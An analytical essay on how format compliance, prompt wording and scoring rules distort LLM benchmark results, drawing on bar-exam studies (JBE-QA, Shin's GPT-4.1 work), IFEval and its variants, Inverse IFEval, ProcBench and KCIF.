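A language model has no printed answer sheet or preparation course. It writes free text, and its compliance with the answer format can range from 0 to 100%. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) split the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar examination from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 separate statements of law, each true or false. They told 26 models to output only a 1 for a correct statement or a 0 for an incorrect one, and recorded how often each model did so.

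Most models followed the required format more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.7% of the time, because it usually added an explanation to its verdict, as in "1. Explanation: According to the position of the case law". Cao and colleagues treated every such reply as a 0, so nearly all of the model's verdicts became "incorrect". They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true statements the model identified with the share of its "true" verdicts that were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055, against 0.488 for random guessing. With four worked examples in the prompt, its compliance rose to 100% and its F1 to 0.751, slightly above the 0.731 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. As with the same model's gain on MMLU, most of the improvement must have come from seeing the required format.

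Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Because 52.4% of the statements are false, marking almost every reply as "incorrect" gives an accuracy just over 50%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have appeared to be guessing.

Worked examples don't always help. LLM-jp-3.1-13B, a small Japanese model, complied every time without them but only 20.2% of the time with them. It gave its digit and then went on to write about cash and extortion, the subject of the last example. Its F1 fell from 0.582 to 0.244.

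### Seven ways to ask a bar question

Even when a model complies almost perfectly, the requested format can change how much it appears to know. Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a practice version of the Multistate Bar Examination in 2022 and tried seven ways of asking for the answer:

- one letter
- one letter with an explanation
- a best answer and a backup
- a best answer and a backup, with an explanation
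- a best answer and a backup, followed by a second prompt to choose between them
- a ranking of all four options
- a ranking of the top three options

Many of these prompts gave similar results, but asking the model to rank its top three answers worked substantially better than the rest. With the best settings the model scored 50.3%, compared with 25% for blind guessing and an average of 68% for human candidates. Only the first choice counted towards that score, so asking for a second and third had improved the first. Bommarito and Katz could not say why, though they speculate that the format helped the model to reject bad options.

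Fewer than 1% of the responses departed from the required layout, for example by saying "My first choice is (D)", and the program that read the answers had rules to accept them. Format errors therefore can't explain the advantage of ranking. The advantage may be partly luck, because Bommarito and Katz ran 107 simulated exams on the same set of questions and reported the best combination of prompt and settings. But the settings made less difference than the choice of prompt, since the ranking prompt averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% at every level of randomness they tried.

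This problem differs from the ones that rescoring exposed. Rescoring the saved outputs could not have recovered the points that GPT-3.5 lost under the other six formats, because the model had chosen different letters. The study also shows that an exam can rely on a model's compliance with a format without reporting it. GPT-3.5 followed a three-line template more than 99% of the time, which was quite good for 2022, but the headline score did not measure this.

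Bommarito and Katz used GPT-3.5's lower-ranked answers to check whether it lacked legal knowledge or was confused by tricky questions. They reasoned that if it knew nothing about an area of law, its second choice should be no better than a guess. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time, against 50% by chance, and among its top three 88% of the time, against 75% by chance.

These figures look more impressive than they are because they include the questions that the first choice already got right. Out of 100 questions, the first choice was wrong on about 50, and the second choice was right on 21 of those. That is 42%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining options. GPT-3.5 therefore had some knowledge that its first choices didn't show, but not much.

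Later models did much better. Shin (2026) notes in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* that GPT-4 reached a passing level on simulated US bar examinations. In 2026, Todo and Ishikawa collected 8,979 multiple-choice questions from eight Japanese professional examinations. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0% on the MMLU sample, exceeded the pass mark in most of these examinations.

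### The Japanese bar examination in its original form

Cao and colleagues split the Japanese questions into single statements, which makes them easier to mark but changes the exam. In the original, a question presents several statements for the candidate to judge together. Some questions ask for one digit per statement, with 1 for correct and 2 for incorrect, so "112" means only the third statement is incorrect. Others list numbered combinations of statements and ask for the number of the correct combination.

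The marking is harsh. When a question groups three or more judgements, a candidate loses two points for one mistake and all the points for two. For example, on a 4-point question with five statements, a candidate who judges four correctly gets 2 points, and one who judges only three correctly gets none.

Shin tested GPT-4.1 on the 2024 paper, keeping this format and marking scheme. The prompt required the model to output only the answer, with no reasons, explanations or symbols. An error of either law or form would lose the mark. To pass, a candidate needed at least 93 marks out of 175 and at least 40% in each of the three subjects.

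Shin compared the ordinary model with a version trained on 2,770 of the true/false items from Cao and colleagues and another trained on questions in the original format. The original-format questions came from a collection of 460, from which Shin held back the 2024 paper. Shin also tried self-verification, in which the model receives the question again with its answer and changes the answer only if it is clearly wrong. The table gives averages over three runs.

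| Version of GPT-4.1 | Total (of 175) | Constitutional law (of 50) | Civil law (of 75) | Criminal law (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 68.3 | 8.0 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| The same, with self-verification | 76.3 | 9.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Trained on true/false items | 64.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| The same, with self-verification | 80.7 | 21.0 | 32.7 | 27.0 |
| Trained on exam-format questions | 92.3 | 20.3 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
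| The same, with self-verification | 94.7 | 22.3 | 42.3 | 30.0 |
| *Pass mark* | *93* | *20* | *30* | *20* |

Training on a few hundred questions in the exam's own format raised the model's score by 24 points, and with self-verification added, the model passed in all three runs. Training on many more true/false items lowered the score by about 4 points.

### Did GPT-4.1 lack the law?

Shin first explains the untrained model's low score by saying that it didn't know enough law. Later, Shin suggests that training in the exam format drew out knowledge the model already had, since the few training questions could hardly contain all the law needed to pass. If so, the low score is poor evidence that the model didn't know enough law.

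The results of Cao and colleagues favour the second explanation. GPT-4.1 had about 99% compliance on their single statements but an F1 of only 0.72 to 0.73, so it did lack some knowledge of the law. But the Constitution was the best or second-best subject for every model they tested, whereas constitutional law was by far GPT-4.1's worst subject in Shin's study, at 8.0 out of 50.

GPT-4.1 got 16% of the marks in constitutional law, and blind guessing might have done better. Shin's sample constitutional question has three statements and is worth 3 points. A guesser who wrote three digits would get all of them right one time in eight, for 3 points, and exactly two right three times in eight, for 1 point, which averages a quarter of the marks. The comparison is rough because the subject may mix several types of question, and a guesser would get a smaller share of the marks on some of them (about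 11% on a five-statement question worth 4 points).

#### The difficulty of judging statements together

The exam's marking scheme could make a fairly knowledgeable model look ignorant. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 73% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The 73% is only a guess at GPT-4.1's accuracy, as F1 measures something slightly different. On a three-statement question, the model would get every statement right 39% of the time and make exactly one mistake 43% of the time, and it would earn 53% of the marks on average. On a five-statement question worth 4 points, it would average 40%.

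The untrained GPT-4.1 got 44% of the marks in civil law and 54% in criminal law. These are about the scores one would expect from its performance on single statements, so they can be explained without any further lack of knowledge or format errors. Its 16% in constitutional law is far below both estimates and needs another explanation.

#### Errors of form

Shin doesn't report format errors separately. The paper does mention that models other than the one trained on the exam format often produced incompatible outputs, such as too many digits. On the sample constitutional question, the model trained on true/false items answered "1112", which is four digits for three statements. After self-verification it answered "121", which has the right length but is still wrong, as the correct answer was "211". (The paper's table gives this "121" one point and another model's "121" none. Under the stated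 rules both should get none.)

That example may be typical. Self-verification raised the same model's score by 13.0 points in constitutional law, but only 2.7 in civil law and 1.0 in criminal law. Rechecking an answer doesn't teach a model any constitutional law, but the self-verification prompt also repeated that the answer must be a number and nothing else. Because the gain was mostly in one subject, it looks like self-verification fixed a systematic failure on one type of question.

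The evidence is weaker for the untrained model. Its constitutional law score also started at 8.0, but self-verification raised it only to 9.7. All of its sample answers had the right number of digits, and it complied almost perfectly with the simpler format that Cao and colleagues used. Format errors may therefore explain much of the damage done by true/false training, but not the untrained model's low scores. In a Japanese conference version of the study, *自己検証 LLMによる日本司法試験短答式試験合格* (2026), Shin suggests that a few worked examples did not give the model enough legal knowledge or enough guidance on the strict format.

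Counting the answers with the wrong number of digits would answer much of this question, and it would require only a few lines of code and no legal expertise.

#### A ban on working

The prompt's ban on written reasoning may also have hurt GPT-4.1's performance. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it doesn't work through a problem before it starts its reply. When a question asks for the number of the right combination, the model has to judge up to five statements and combine the results before writing that number, whereas human candidates can make notes in the margin.

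Cao and colleagues provide some evidence of how much reasoning helps. They ran three Claude models with and without it, and with four worked examples all three complied at least 99.9% of the time either way. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.751 to 0.828 for Sonnet 4.5, from 0.799 to 0.861 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.738 to 0.776 for Sonnet 4. Gains of that size on single statements would grow when a question combines several. A model whose accuracy on each statement rose from 73% to 80% would get three in a row right 51% of the time instead of 39%.

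Every version of GPT-4.1 in Shin's study worked under the same ban on written reasoning, so the ban can't be the whole reason one version beat another. It could well be part of the reason even the best version got only 54% of the marks. Shin didn't test a prompt that allowed written reasoning.

Of the four explanations, lack of legal knowledge seems least able to account for the 24-point gain from training in the exam format. About half of the gain came in constitutional law, the subject where the model was least likely to lack the knowledge it needed. The other explanations are hard to tell apart because the training could have taught the model to write the right number of digits, to judge statements jointly, or both.

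### When the clinical question changes

Medical licensing examinations also rest on the assumptions that a candidate who answers correctly has applied knowledge instead of remembering the answer, that rewording a question won't change the candidate's answer, and that a candidate will notice if none of the options is right. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested these three assumptions on eight models, using four sets of clinical multiple-choice questions.

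The study started from questions that the models had already answered correctly, then altered the prompts and checked whether the answers stayed right. Applied to the constellation question from MMLU, the alterations would look like this:

| Assumption | First alteration | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is applied | Shuffle the four options | Mix the right answer with 25 wrong ones |
| Rewording doesn't matter | Ask whether Cassiopeia is the right answer, true or false | Ask the same without showing the other options |
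| A missing answer is noticed | Replace Cassiopeia with "None of the above" | Remove that option too, and tell the model to reply "None of the above" if no option is right |

Most of the larger models handled shuffling well. The small models did not, and they were more consistent on the true/false versions than on the shuffled ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers, even though they also had the knowledge to work them out.

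That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Random guessing gets half of true/false questions right but only a quarter of four-option ones, so chance explains some of the higher consistency. A bias toward certain letters would also cause a model to make mistakes when the options are reordered, whether or not it had seen the question before. The result does show that a model can fail one version of a question and pass another that requires much the same medical knowledge.

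All the models had trouble when the right answer was missing, and they were often inconsistent even when "None of the above" was listed as an option. When it appeared only as an instruction, most of them gave the right response less than 40% of the time. The medical content and the correct reply are the same in both cases, so the extra failures come from how the model handles an instruction that competes with a list of plausible options, rather than from a lack of clinical knowledge. The instruction-only version comes closer to testing mechanical instruction following than anything else in the study, but it isn't a pure test because the model must first recognise that every option is wrong.

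Wen and colleagues expect people to handle most of these changes well, though they didn't test this. They acknowledge that human candidates have habits of their own, and that adding "None of the above" while leaving the right answer in place would probably make people inconsistent too.

This study did not score format compliance either. The researchers normalised any reply longer than one character by hand, which was sensible for a study of clinical knowledge. But the published scores, from 54% to 92% on the licensing questions, therefore don't show which models' replies needed normalising.

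### A new question type is also a new task

If a single answer format is the problem, a benchmark can use several. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 art history questions in seven formats. Of these, 203 came from the US Advanced Placement examination, which high school students take for college-level courses, and 668 from exercises on Renaissance painting for Italian secondary schools.

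Models that scored almost the same on single-answer multiple choice differed widely on the other formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.7%, but on finding the wrong words in a text, Sonnet scored 6.2% and Gemini 78.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice but only 23.9% on filling gaps without a word list. Ten of the twelve models scored over 50 points higher on their best format than on their worst.

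Spinaci and colleagues conclude that knowing art history and using that knowledge are distinct capabilities, and that single-format tests overestimate what models can reliably do. Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to scores on the other exercises, but because each question appeared in only one format, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from format.

Changing the question type changes what a student has to do. Choosing Cassiopeia from four options takes recognition. Filling the gap in "The W-shaped constellation in the northern sky is ___" takes recall. Finding the mistake in "Cassiopeia is a bright S-shaped constellation in the northern sky" takes checking every word against what one knows. A student could easily manage the first and fail the third without ignoring the instructions.

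The scoring rules also differ between formats. The last column of this table gives the odds of a correct response compared with single-answer multiple choice, adjusted for the model, the language and the presence of an image.

| Format | Scoring rule | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with several right answers | Partial credit | 1.66 |
| True/false statements | Share judged correctly | 0.94 |
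| Placing words in a text | Share placed correctly | 0.73 |
| Filling gaps freely | Share filled correctly, near matches accepted | 0.43 |
| Filling gaps from a word list | Share filled correctly, exact matches only | 0.26 |
| Finding wrong words | Partial credit | 0.045 |

A model that gets 95% on multiple choice has odds of success of 19 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the smallest figure, 0.045, gives about 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of success.

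The demands of the task do not easily explain some of these differences. The models did worse when choosing from a list than when recalling the word unaided, though choosing ought to be easier. Harder passages or the stricter rule for matching words might be responsible. Spinaci and colleagues attribute the high figure for questions with several right answers to partial credit. Language also complicates the comparison, because the US questions were all single-answer multiple choice in English and every other format appeared only in Italian. The adjustment for language therefore has to rely on the multiple-choice questions alone.

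Every format also required the reply in strict JSON, and the study reports accuracy without a separate rate of compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 6.2% on finding wrong words could therefore mean that it missed the errors or that it reported them in a way the program couldn't match. The study's other experiment gives some reason to suspect that the form of the reply matters. Each model had to answer the same 871 questions again and justify each answer in two to four sentences. On filling gaps from a word list, the average score rose by only 2.0 points, but one model gained 40.9 and another lost 35.0. Writing a justification might well help a model pick the right word, but it is harder to see how it could reduce another model's knowledge of Renaissance painting so much.

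## Do tests built for instruction following avoid the problem?

IFEval keeps subject knowledge out of the score by checking only whether a response meets the constraints in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues built the test in 2023 from 541 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a blog post or an email, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types. A program checks each constraint, for example by counting words or searching for commas, but doesn't check whether the response makes sense.

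Attaching constraints at random would have produced impossible requests, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and tested only one phrasing of each constraint. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

IFEval has a strict and a loose score, but neither depends on a right answer, so the terms mean something different than they do for exams. For the strict score, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it tries eight versions of the response, with the markers for bold type, the first line and the last line removed in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This helps a model that opens with "Sure, here it is:" or puts a required closing phrase in bold. It can also let through a response that exceeded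 its word limit by one line.

GPT-4, the stronger of the two models in the original study, satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. This 2.4-point gap is reassuringly small, given that different ways of reading the same output changed some mathematics scores by more than 60 points.

### Passing without a useful answer

One IFEval prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style and without commas. According to *instruction_following_eval*, a packaged version of the test that uses this prompt as its example, the scoring program checks only for commas. The program rejects blank responses, but any other response without commas would get full marks, even if it contained no itinerary.

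False answers can pass too. For another prompt, the model must give the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, the location and the year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the program checks only the length, so it would also accept a wrong name, location and year. In a third example, the model has to repeat the request and then invent a funny name for a new time zone. The response offers "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and describes the name as alliterative, when in fact it rhymes. Zhou and colleagues rightly list the response as a pass, because the only constraint was to repeat the request.

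Leaving out content checks makes sense because they would bring back the exam's problem. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, also defend the omission, arguing that a response has to satisfy its constraints before it can count as following the whole prompt. That is true, but a response can satisfy them and still be useless, so an IFEval score is roughly an upper limit on how often the model did what the user wanted.

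### Ten versions of one request

By December 2025 the best models had almost reached the maximum score on IFEval. Dong and colleagues report 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 95.6% for another commercial model, a difference of about two prompts out of 541. Small models still vary widely (Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.0%), but the test is no longer much use for finding which leading model follows instructions best. Its scores also don't show how well those models follow other constraints, where Pyatkin and colleagues found large drops in performance, or whether they would pass the same prompts again after small changes.

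Dong and colleagues investigated the effect of small changes with IFEval++, which adds nine new prompts to each of the original 541, three of each of these kinds:

- the same request in different words
- the same request with an extra instruction that the program ignores when marking
- a close variant, usually with a slightly different constraint of the same type

One prompt calls for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. The extra instruction is to separate paragraphs with a single blank line, and the variant calls for around 450 words. A language model wrote the new prompts, and a checking program built around GPT-5-mini screened out faulty ones. A model gets credit for a group of ten prompts only if it passes all of them.

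The last column of this table, calculated from the IFEval scores, shows the expected result if every version were equally hard and a model's failures were random.

| Model | IFEval | All ten versions | Expected with random failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
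| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, so GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% doesn't mean that rewording a prompt makes it 17.5 points worse. A model that passed each prompt 97.6% of the time, with random failures, would also score 78.4%. All five models did much better than random failures would predict, so their failures must cluster on certain requests. Dong and colleagues also express each fall as a share of the original score, which makes the falls look larger (61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B).

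The change in rankings is harder to dismiss. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++, so a model's score on single prompts is an imperfect guide to how consistent it is.

A smaller experiment by the same team shows more clearly that some failures don't come from a lack of skill. The researchers took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts. Any text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so a model able to write a short enough text for the first prompt could also have done so for the second.

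Dong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B try each prompt three times and used a program to select a response that passed. Qwen3-4B then scored higher than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did with one attempt. More attempts give any model more chances to pass, but the small model could evidently produce compliant responses to most of these prompts.

The same gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time appears in much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The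 best result on this measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop is also arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each question right would get four in a row right about 89% of the time if its mistakes were random. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results therefore don't show how often a leading model fails at everyday tasks.

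The exam's results are even weaker evidence about instruction following in particular, because visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers and only 13 of the 136 families test whether a model follows formatting rules or prohibitions. But the exam's design addresses the mixing of several skills in one prompt, a problem that affects many instruction tests. Kelly and colleagues found that broad categories often caused this in a pilot set of 500 prompts, so they divided the material into 23 narrower abilities and required each original question to target just one.

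### When following an instruction takes skill

An exam can record a formatting slip as missing knowledge, and an instruction-following test can record a missing skill as a failure to follow instructions. IFEval's ban on commas requires almost no skill, but another of its constraints is to use a certain letter a given number of times. A model may try to do that and miscount.

The problem is much worse in the study by Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can’t Follow*. On 14 October 2025 they gave 20 short prompts to 256 models and compared each response with an expected output. The models passed 43.7% of the time overall, 66.9% on prompts in the "constraint compliance" category and 12.0% on those in "string manipulation". Five of the prompts show how different the tasks were:

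| Task | Expected output | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a given sentence about a tall iron building | The same sentence | 70.7% |
| Copy the number 10007 | 10007 | 66.4% |
| Subtract one diagonal of a 3×3 grid of numbers from the other | 0 | 12.5% |
| Reverse the first five letters of "Richard", put them in parentheses and add ":OK" | (ahciR):OK | 7.8% |
| Remove the vowels and spaces from "ARTIFIC4AL INTE11IGENCE", reverse it, add a hyphen every three characters and use lower case | cng-11t-nl4-cft-r | 2.7% |

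A model that answers "(ahcir):OK" has carried out every step but written one capital letter in lowercase. It gets zero, the same score as a model that ignores the request and replies with a paragraph about the name Richard. The 12.0% for string manipulation therefore measures how well models handle individual letters together with how well they follow instructions.

The category names are also misleading. All three "constraint compliance" prompts only ask the model to copy something. One of them, labeled "Sentence Without E", supplies a sentence that already avoids the letter. Ten of the 20 prompts only require copying, and two more include the expected output. The "Prime After 10000" prompt tells the model to output 10007. Young and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models did better on this prompt than on reversing a few letters, since finding a prime number sounds harder, but the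 models only had to copy the number.

The ten pure copying prompts require no knowledge and hardly any skill, yet on average more than a third of the models failed each one. This would be good evidence of poor instruction following if the marking were reliable, but it may not be. Nearly any model from 2025 should manage the subtraction in the table, so the 12.5% pass rate suggests either that many models showed their working when told to output only the integer, or that something went wrong in the marking. The paper also gives two different pass rates for the iron building sentence, 96.1% in the text and 70.7% in a chart.

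Each model had one attempt at each prompt, and the whole string manipulation category rests on four prompts. An awkward phrase in one of them could shift the score for that supposed skill by several points. Models also had only ten seconds to respond, which Young and colleagues concede may have hurt slower ones. The limit may have mattered less than it seems, because 99.4% of requests succeeded. If a timeout counted as a failed request, timeouts account for at most about 30 of the 5,120 results. The only model that passed all 20 tests was a Qwen reasoning model.

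### Procedures with up to 95 steps

Another way to avoid testing subject knowledge is to give the model a complete procedure and see whether it can follow the steps. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) does this with 23 kinds of task, most of them operations on letters, words or lists. In one, the model starts with "hchouumkd" and deletes a c, then a u, then an h and so on, writing down the string after each deletion. Each procedure has between 2 and 25 steps, and a response counts as an exact match only if every intermediate string is correct.

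OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model overall, got 65.6% of procedures with 2 to 6 steps exactly right, but only 33.3% of those with 17 to 25 steps. GPT-4o converted every response into a standard format before marking, so models didn't lose marks for layout, though conversion errors could have lowered their scores. These models are from 2024, and current ones would presumably do much better.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps. The model receives two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 − S2", and must return the final value to three decimal places. Across 14 open models, average accuracy fell from 61% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The study included no commercial frontier models, and several of the models tested were small.

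Panda and colleagues interpret the fall as a weakness in following instructions faithfully. But even rare slips can make a long procedure fail. A model that got each step right 98.3% of the time would finish a 95-step procedure without a mistake only about 20% of the time. A careful person working without a calculator might do no better, and we would not say that person had ignored the instructions.

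The study's scores depend heavily on arithmetic. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The instructions have the same structure in each case and are equally easy to understand, so most of the gap must come from how hard the calculations are (some products exceed 10¹⁹⁰).

Keeping track of earlier values is a skill too. In the simplest procedures, each step used only the result of the step before. When a step could also use a result from up to seven steps earlier, accuracy fell by about 18 points. When a model picks the wrong earlier value, the error comes from losing track of the values rather than from ignoring the instruction.

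Some of the fall in accuracy from 61% to 20% may also come from problems with answer extraction. Models had to put the final number between a pair of tags, and a response without them counted as wrong. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, while accuracy fell by 41. Missing answers could therefore account for up to three-fifths of the decline, although some of those responses would have been wrong anyway.

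The models' written working is better evidence that they stopped following the procedure. As the number of required steps increased, the share of responses showing too few steps rose from 24% to 51%. This evidence is still ambiguous, because the prompt told models to return only the final answer, so a model could do several steps without writing them down and still follow the prompt. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters often answered without showing intermediate steps.

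Fujisawa and colleagues would probably not regard the mixture as a flaw, because they consider instruction following a special form of reasoning in which the steps to the answer are already given. This description suits a 25-step procedure, and a user who needs the procedure done correctly has no reason to care which ability failed. But it fits a ban on commas poorly, since a model can comply without reasoning through any steps. A single score for both kinds of instruction would be hard to interpret.

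### Instructions that go against training

Skill matters less when an instruction is easy to carry out but conflicts with a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 questions designed to create such conflicts, half in English and half in Chinese. Developers usually train models on tidy, correct and well-organised responses, so the questions require things like code without comments, advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, and deliberately wrong answers to simple factual questions. Zhang and colleagues compare the questions to those in an IQ test, which people seldom meet in daily life, and don't claim that every instruction is useful in itself.

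A program can't check all of this, so language models marked the responses. They agreed with human experts 98% of the time, up from 88% before Zhang and colleagues chose a separate judge for each type of question and improved the judging prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, with 75.7% in English. The table gives English scores on four of the eight types for some of the other models. "Thinking" versions are reasoning models.

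| Model | Code without comments | Unusual layout | Deliberately wrong answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 80.1% | 47.5% | 90.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 71.7% | 32.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 79.7% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 85.4% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

These models score within six points of each other on code without comments, but their scores range from 21.9% to 90.3% on deliberately wrong answers. Like the drops that Pyatkin and colleagues found, this difference between tasks is evidence against a single general skill of following instructions.

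Lack of knowledge can hardly explain the low scores for deliberately wrong answers. A model that knows the answer to a simple question can easily give a different one, and a model that doesn't know it will usually be wrong by accident. The non-thinking Qwen model's score of 21.9% must therefore be due mostly to a trained tendency to answer correctly, which the test was designed to detect.

Writing without bullet points or paragraph breaks comes closest to mechanical instruction following, because it doesn't take counting or spelling. GPT-5 scored 72.7% on unusual layouts such as these in English, compared with 95.9% on IFEval. The type has 41 questions in each language, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap suggests that a model with a near-perfect IFEval score can still often fail to follow easy instructions. Similarly, the non-thinking Qwen model ranked fifth among the models compared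 on IFEval and at least eight places lower on Inverse IFEval.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps because it gives a model room to plan and to check a draft against the instruction. The overall scores support this, as the thinking version of Qwen3-235B beat the non-thinking one 54.2% to 40.3% in English and 70.6% to 43.3% in Chinese. But the thinking version did far worse on question correction in both languages. These questions appear to contain a factual error that the model has to detect, which takes knowledge of the subject and a readiness to depart from the usual pattern of answering. A low score could therefore mean that the model missed the error or that it detected it and answered anyway, so this part of the test has the same ambiguity as an exam.

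## What happens when simple instructions are added to exam questions?

Adding one short instruction to exam questions lowered the scores of the best models of 2024 by about 30 points on KCIF, a benchmark that Murthy and colleagues built at IBM Research. They took existing exam questions and told the model to make a simple change to its answer before printing it, such as reversing it or adding one. The expected output depends on both the right answer and the instruction, so a program can check the two together. A wrong answer in the right form fails, though it would get full marks on IFEval.

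### Changing the names of the answers

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried an earlier version of this idea in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. A verbalizer is a rule about which word to print for each class of answer. If the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, a natural verbalizer has the model print "positive" for a positive review, a neutral one "foo", and a flipped one "negative". The model has to make the same judgement about the review each time, and none of these words is hard to print.

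Li and colleagues applied twelve verbalizers (rules for which word names each class) to nine sets of two-class questions, with 100 examples for each combination. The strongest models did almost as well with neutral labels as with natural ones. When the class names were flipped, GPT-4 and ChatGPT did about as well on average as random guessing.

On one set of film reviews, flipping the label names lowered GPT-4's score by only 5 points. On a set called SICK, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, flipping them lowered the score by 99 points, to about zero. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 presumably kept printing the natural labels. Li and colleagues suggest that the swap is harder on SICK because judging how two sentences relate takes more reasoning. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing helped a lot on such questions, but its average with flipped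 names was still 24.3 points below its average with natural ones. A model can evidently follow an instruction on one kind of question and fail to follow it on another, so a test needs more than one kind.

*ChEF* (2023) adapted the method to lettered options, for models that handle both images and text. It tells the model to replace A, B, C and D with other labels, then counts how often the new answer corresponds to the model's original one. This reduces the influence of accuracy, because a model can follow the instruction perfectly while getting the question wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used the same method, with twelve sets of labels, on the nine datasets that Li and colleagues used.

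### One question, eight expected outputs

KCIF draws on MMLU-Pro and four other sets of questions. MathQA has mathematics word problems with five options, and the other three sets have two options per question. BoolQ has true/false questions about a passage, PIQA tests practical common sense, and Winogrande has sentences with a gap that one of two words fills. The full benchmark uses 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and up to 1,500 from each of the other sets. Murthy and colleagues used a smaller version, with roughly a tenth as many questions, for the models that cost most to run.

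One MathQA question says that a 20% cut in the price of salt lets a shopper buy 2 kg more for 100 rupees, and asks for the original price per kilogram. The options are (a) 12.6, (b) 12.1, (c) 12.5, (d) 12.4 and (e) 12.7. The shopper saves 20 rupees, which buys 2 kg at the new price. The new price is therefore 10 rupees and the old one was 12.5. Under KCIF's rules, the expected outputs would be:

| Instruction | Expected output |
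|---|---|
| Print the label of the right answer | c |
| Print its text | 12.5 |
| Print it to two decimal places | 12.50 |
| Add one to it | 13.5 |
| Print it backwards | 5.21 |
| Add "ENDOFRESPONSE" to the end | 12.5ENDOFRESPONSE |
| List the wrong options in ascending order | ['12.1', '12.4', '12.6', '12.7'] |
| Sort all the options and join their last characters | 14567 |

Other instructions change the case of the answer's letters. For a Winogrande question whose answer is "desks", the expected output is DESKS for upper case and DeSkS for alternating case.

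Each prompt includes only one of these instructions, along with a request to think step by step and finish with "Response:" followed by the final output. A program finds that output, removes stray spaces and quotation marks, and scores it zero unless it exactly matches the expected string.

### Telling the errors apart

Because the options are known in advance, so are many of the mistakes a model could make. KCIF's program lists them and notes what each one means. If the instruction for the salt question is to add one, the lists work like this:

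| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
| 13.5 | Correct |
| 12.5, or the letter c | Instruction error |
| 13.6 | Knowledge error (the model added one to a wrong option) |
| 12.6 | Both |
| Reasoning with no final answer | Unclassified |

No second model has to judge the response. The two kinds of error can overlap. When the expected output was HEADPHONE, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote "clock", which was both the wrong word and in lower case. Adding the error rates for knowledge and instructions therefore doesn't give the total error rate.

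Murthy and colleagues classify about 80% of errors this way. They kept the lists narrow to make matches reliable, so the program misses any mistake they didn't anticipate. They also made no lists for instructions to sort or combine several options.

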